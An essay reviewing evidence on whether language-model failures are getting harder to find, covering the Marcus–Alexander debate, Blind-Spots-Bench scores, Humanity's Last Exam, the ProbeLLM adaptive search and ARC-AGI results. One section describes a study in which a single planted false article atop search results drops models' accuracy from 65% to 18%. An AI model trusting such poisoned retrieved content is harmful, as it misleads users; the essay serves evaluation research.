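Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he thought they still did not understand the physical and social world, and that more text would not fix this. He offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to the then-unreleased GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He allowed that they might find fewer "absolute howlers per attempt", or need three paragraphs instead of one to cause a failure.

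Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many failures. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, perhaps meaning that it would do better than a ten-year-old. He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

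Alexander and Marcus both expected old failures to disappear and new ones to turn up. They disagreed about whether larger models of the same kind could eventually learn to reason as people do. Alexander thought the failures were little evidence either way. Marcus considered them signs of a basic flaw, though in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* he denied Alexander's suggestion that he had claimed to prove it.

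New failures were easy to find in 2022. When people discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" improved GPT-3's answers, Davis added the phrase to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born. According to Marcus, Davis got this failure on his first try. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) gives a longer list of new prompts, most of which produced clearly wrong answers. Davis says the list somewhat favours failures but includes most of his experiments, except for one type of question that he expected GPT-3 to answer well. He therefore probably needed only about two attempts per failure.

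GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's article correctly. One reader suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the prompts, but another had reworded a couple and found that it did just as well. A new failure was still not hard to find. In the same discussion, a reader showed GPT-4 giving "third" as the third word of a sentence when it was "the".

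### Student questions from October 2025

*Blind-Spots-Bench* repeats this kind of retest with many more questions. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL collected about 287 questions at five per student, which implies nearly 60 students. They kept 235 after filtering, of which 108 use only text, 43 are about a picture and 84 ask the model to draw one. One question asks what shape a square would be if every square were a circle and every circle were a triangle.

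By mid-2026, the best models answered most of the text questions correctly. Each model answered every question except the drawing tasks four times, without tools and with thinking mode on where available. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers against solutions the researchers had written, and agreed with human graders on 96.6% of a sample of written answers.

| Model | Text questions: average accuracy | Text questions: right at least once in four tries | Questions about pictures: average accuracy |
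|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 76.9% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 82.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.9% | 90.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 90.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 89.8% | 58.7% |

A question that a model answers correctly in one of four runs counts as 25% towards its average accuracy, but as a full success in the next column. The second measure suits a user who can recognise a right answer and is willing to ask again, while the average suits someone who asks once and trusts the reply.

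The two columns show how stable the failures are. GPT-5 answered wrong 29.4% of the time, and it answered 17.6% of the questions wrong in all four runs. The questions it never got right therefore account for 60% of its wrong answers, and the rest were on questions it answered correctly at least once.

Every question was supposed to have defeated a leading model, yet GPT-5, which was already available when the students collected the questions, answers 71% of them correctly. GPT-5.5 answers 84%, a gain of only 13 points. GPT-5's score may be so high because the students caught some chance failures, or used a different chatbot or a weaker setting. The researchers say only that the questions mainly targeted two leading models.

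The improvement since then is smaller but still substantial. Accuracy on the text questions rose by 13 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and by 23 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone picking text questions from the set at random would need between three and four attempts to make GPT-5 fail, and about six with GPT-5.5. Tasks involving pictures remain much harder. On questions about pictures, it takes between two and three attempts to make GPT-5.5 fail and about three with Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model got more than 55% of the drawing tasks right.

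Nobody counted the questions that students tried and discarded because a model answered them correctly, so we can't tell from the set how hard its failures were to find. The set also has no human baseline, only the students' and researchers' judgement that the questions are easy for people. The researchers probably lowered every model's score by removing questions that models solved easily.

### A larger rise on expert questions

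Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose much further. OpenAI's o1 answered 8.0% of the full set correctly in early 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% on the text-only questions in September 2026. Artificial Analysis's text-only set, for example, has 2,158 of the 2,500 questions. If Opus 5.5 answered 61.4% of those correctly and missed every question with an image, it would still score 53% on the full set, so leaving out the image questions explains little of the rise.

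Chance also explains less here than it does for the students' questions, because the older models got only a few percent right on a second try. Each question had to make several models fail, which had probably removed many questions that a model had failed only by chance.

Web access can raise scores further. On the exam by Phan and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. Because the exam is public, a model with web access might find the answers online. For the test with tools, Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the exam and marked answers wrong if the model appeared to have taken them from such pages. A model could still have seen some of the answers during training.

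### Why do failures disappear?

An old failure can disappear because the new model is better in general, because its makers trained it on the published question, because it uses thinking mode, or because the original failure was bad luck. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run the old model again and test both models on fresh variants, meaning unpublished questions of the same type and difficulty. The results might look like this made-up example:

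| | Old model, first run | Old model, second run | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published questions | 0% | 30% | 90% |
| Fresh variants | 30% | 30% | 75% |

The old model scores 0% at first because the published questions include only ones it got wrong. Its second run shows that chance accounts for 30 points of the apparent 90-point gain. The new model beats the old one by 45 points on the fresh variants, so that much of the gain carries over to new questions. The remaining 15 points are specific to the published questions, which suggests that the new model has seen them. Testing the new model with thinking mode off would show how much of the 45-point gain depends on thinking mode.

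*Blind-Spots-Bench* provides part of this comparison because it includes models from when the students collected the questions. All the models in the table had thinking mode on, so that setting can't explain the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. But if some students used chatbots with thinking mode off, it may explain why GPT-5 did so well on questions that leading models had failed.

Models that score higher on Artificial Analysis' general index of model ability also tend to score higher on the students' questions, which suggests that general improvement plays a part. However, open-weight models did worse on the students' questions than closed models with similar index scores. The researchers suggest that developers may have optimised their models for the skills that well-known tests measure. If so, progress on those tests may overstate how well a model handles unusual questions.

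Tests with fresh variants have given mixed results. Alexander's similar examples and the reworded prompts for GPT-4 both suggested real improvement, but these were informal checks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on Nezhurina and colleagues' original sibling problem but not on the version with two people, a weakness that retesting only the original would not have revealed.

### New searches against newer models

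Newer models can solve problems that older models failed, while new failures remain easy to find. Scores on puzzle tests, for example, depend heavily on the age of the test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the model scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, 90.4% on the second and 30.2% on the third, which had come out that March. But new tests don't stay hard for long. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version under ARC Prize's standard conditions. Scores on the third version also depend on how efficiently a model plays, so a low score doesn't directly measure how often the model is wrong.

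An automated search that adapts to each model gives a more direct comparison. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start from existing questions and let a language model write new ones, using web search and code to check the answers. The software either moves to a new topic or makes small changes to an earlier question. It represents the questions as a branching tree and follows the branch with the highest value of

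$$\frac{E}{N} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions already tried from that branch, $E$ is how many of them the model failed, and $M$ is the number tried from the branch above it. The first term favours branches that have produced many failures. The second favours branches that the software has rarely tried, and $\beta$ sets how much this matters.

Newer models failed somewhat less often under this search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, failed on 50% to 68% of the questions, depending on the starting set, while Grok 4.1 Fast, from late 2025, failed on 35% to 47%. An apparent failure therefore took 1.5 to 2 attempts with the older model and 2 to 3 with the newer one. The models come from different companies, so the gap may not be due to age alone.

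Some methods work almost as well on each new generation of models as on the last. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested models that answer questions by searching a collection of artificial web pages. In one condition, a single false article appeared at the top of the search results. The models could still read other pages and run unlimited searches.

| Model | Right with ordinary results | Right with one false article on top |
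|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |

With ordinary search results, it took an average of 1.4 attempts to get a wrong answer from GPT-4o and 2.9 from GPT-5. With the false article, it took 1.0 and 1.2. A user who asks ordinary questions would therefore notice a large improvement, but someone who can plant a false article would notice very little. The researchers also gave a sample of the questions to people and concluded that people could answer them from the same search results by checking sources in the usual way.

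Impossible questions also still caused failures in several models that coped well with milder changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models, none of them new that year, on questions altered at five levels of increasing severity. Accuracy held up fairly well through the first four levels. The fifth included questions with impossible premises, on which all four models failed almost completely. Between the unchanged questions and the fifth level, accuracy fell from 98% to 65% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 89% to 41% for GPT-4o mini.

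Yet even this weakness can disappear quickly. Claude Opus 5 accepted nearly all of Yang and Wang's impossible beams, but Claude Opus 5.5, released two months later, rejected them all. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a program generated the designs at random. But the SaliTrap results show that other recent models still have similar weaknesses.

Finding new failures seems to be getting harder for people who keep looking in the same area. The linguistics expert who wrote tasks for OpenAI needed about twice as long per task with GPT-5 as with o3. Falling AdvScores for older question sets and rising scores on fixed sets are weaker evidence, because they show only that newer models handle old questions better.

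Marcus's proposed bet was close to the right experiment, but it would have tested only whether he and Davis could find many failures in a day. If they had searched GPT-3 and GPT-4 for a day each and counted every attempt, they could have tested his guess that GPT-4 would make fewer glaring errors per attempt. They would also have needed to alternate between the models, so that practice or a shortage of ideas didn't favour one. Other people would have needed to confirm the failures.
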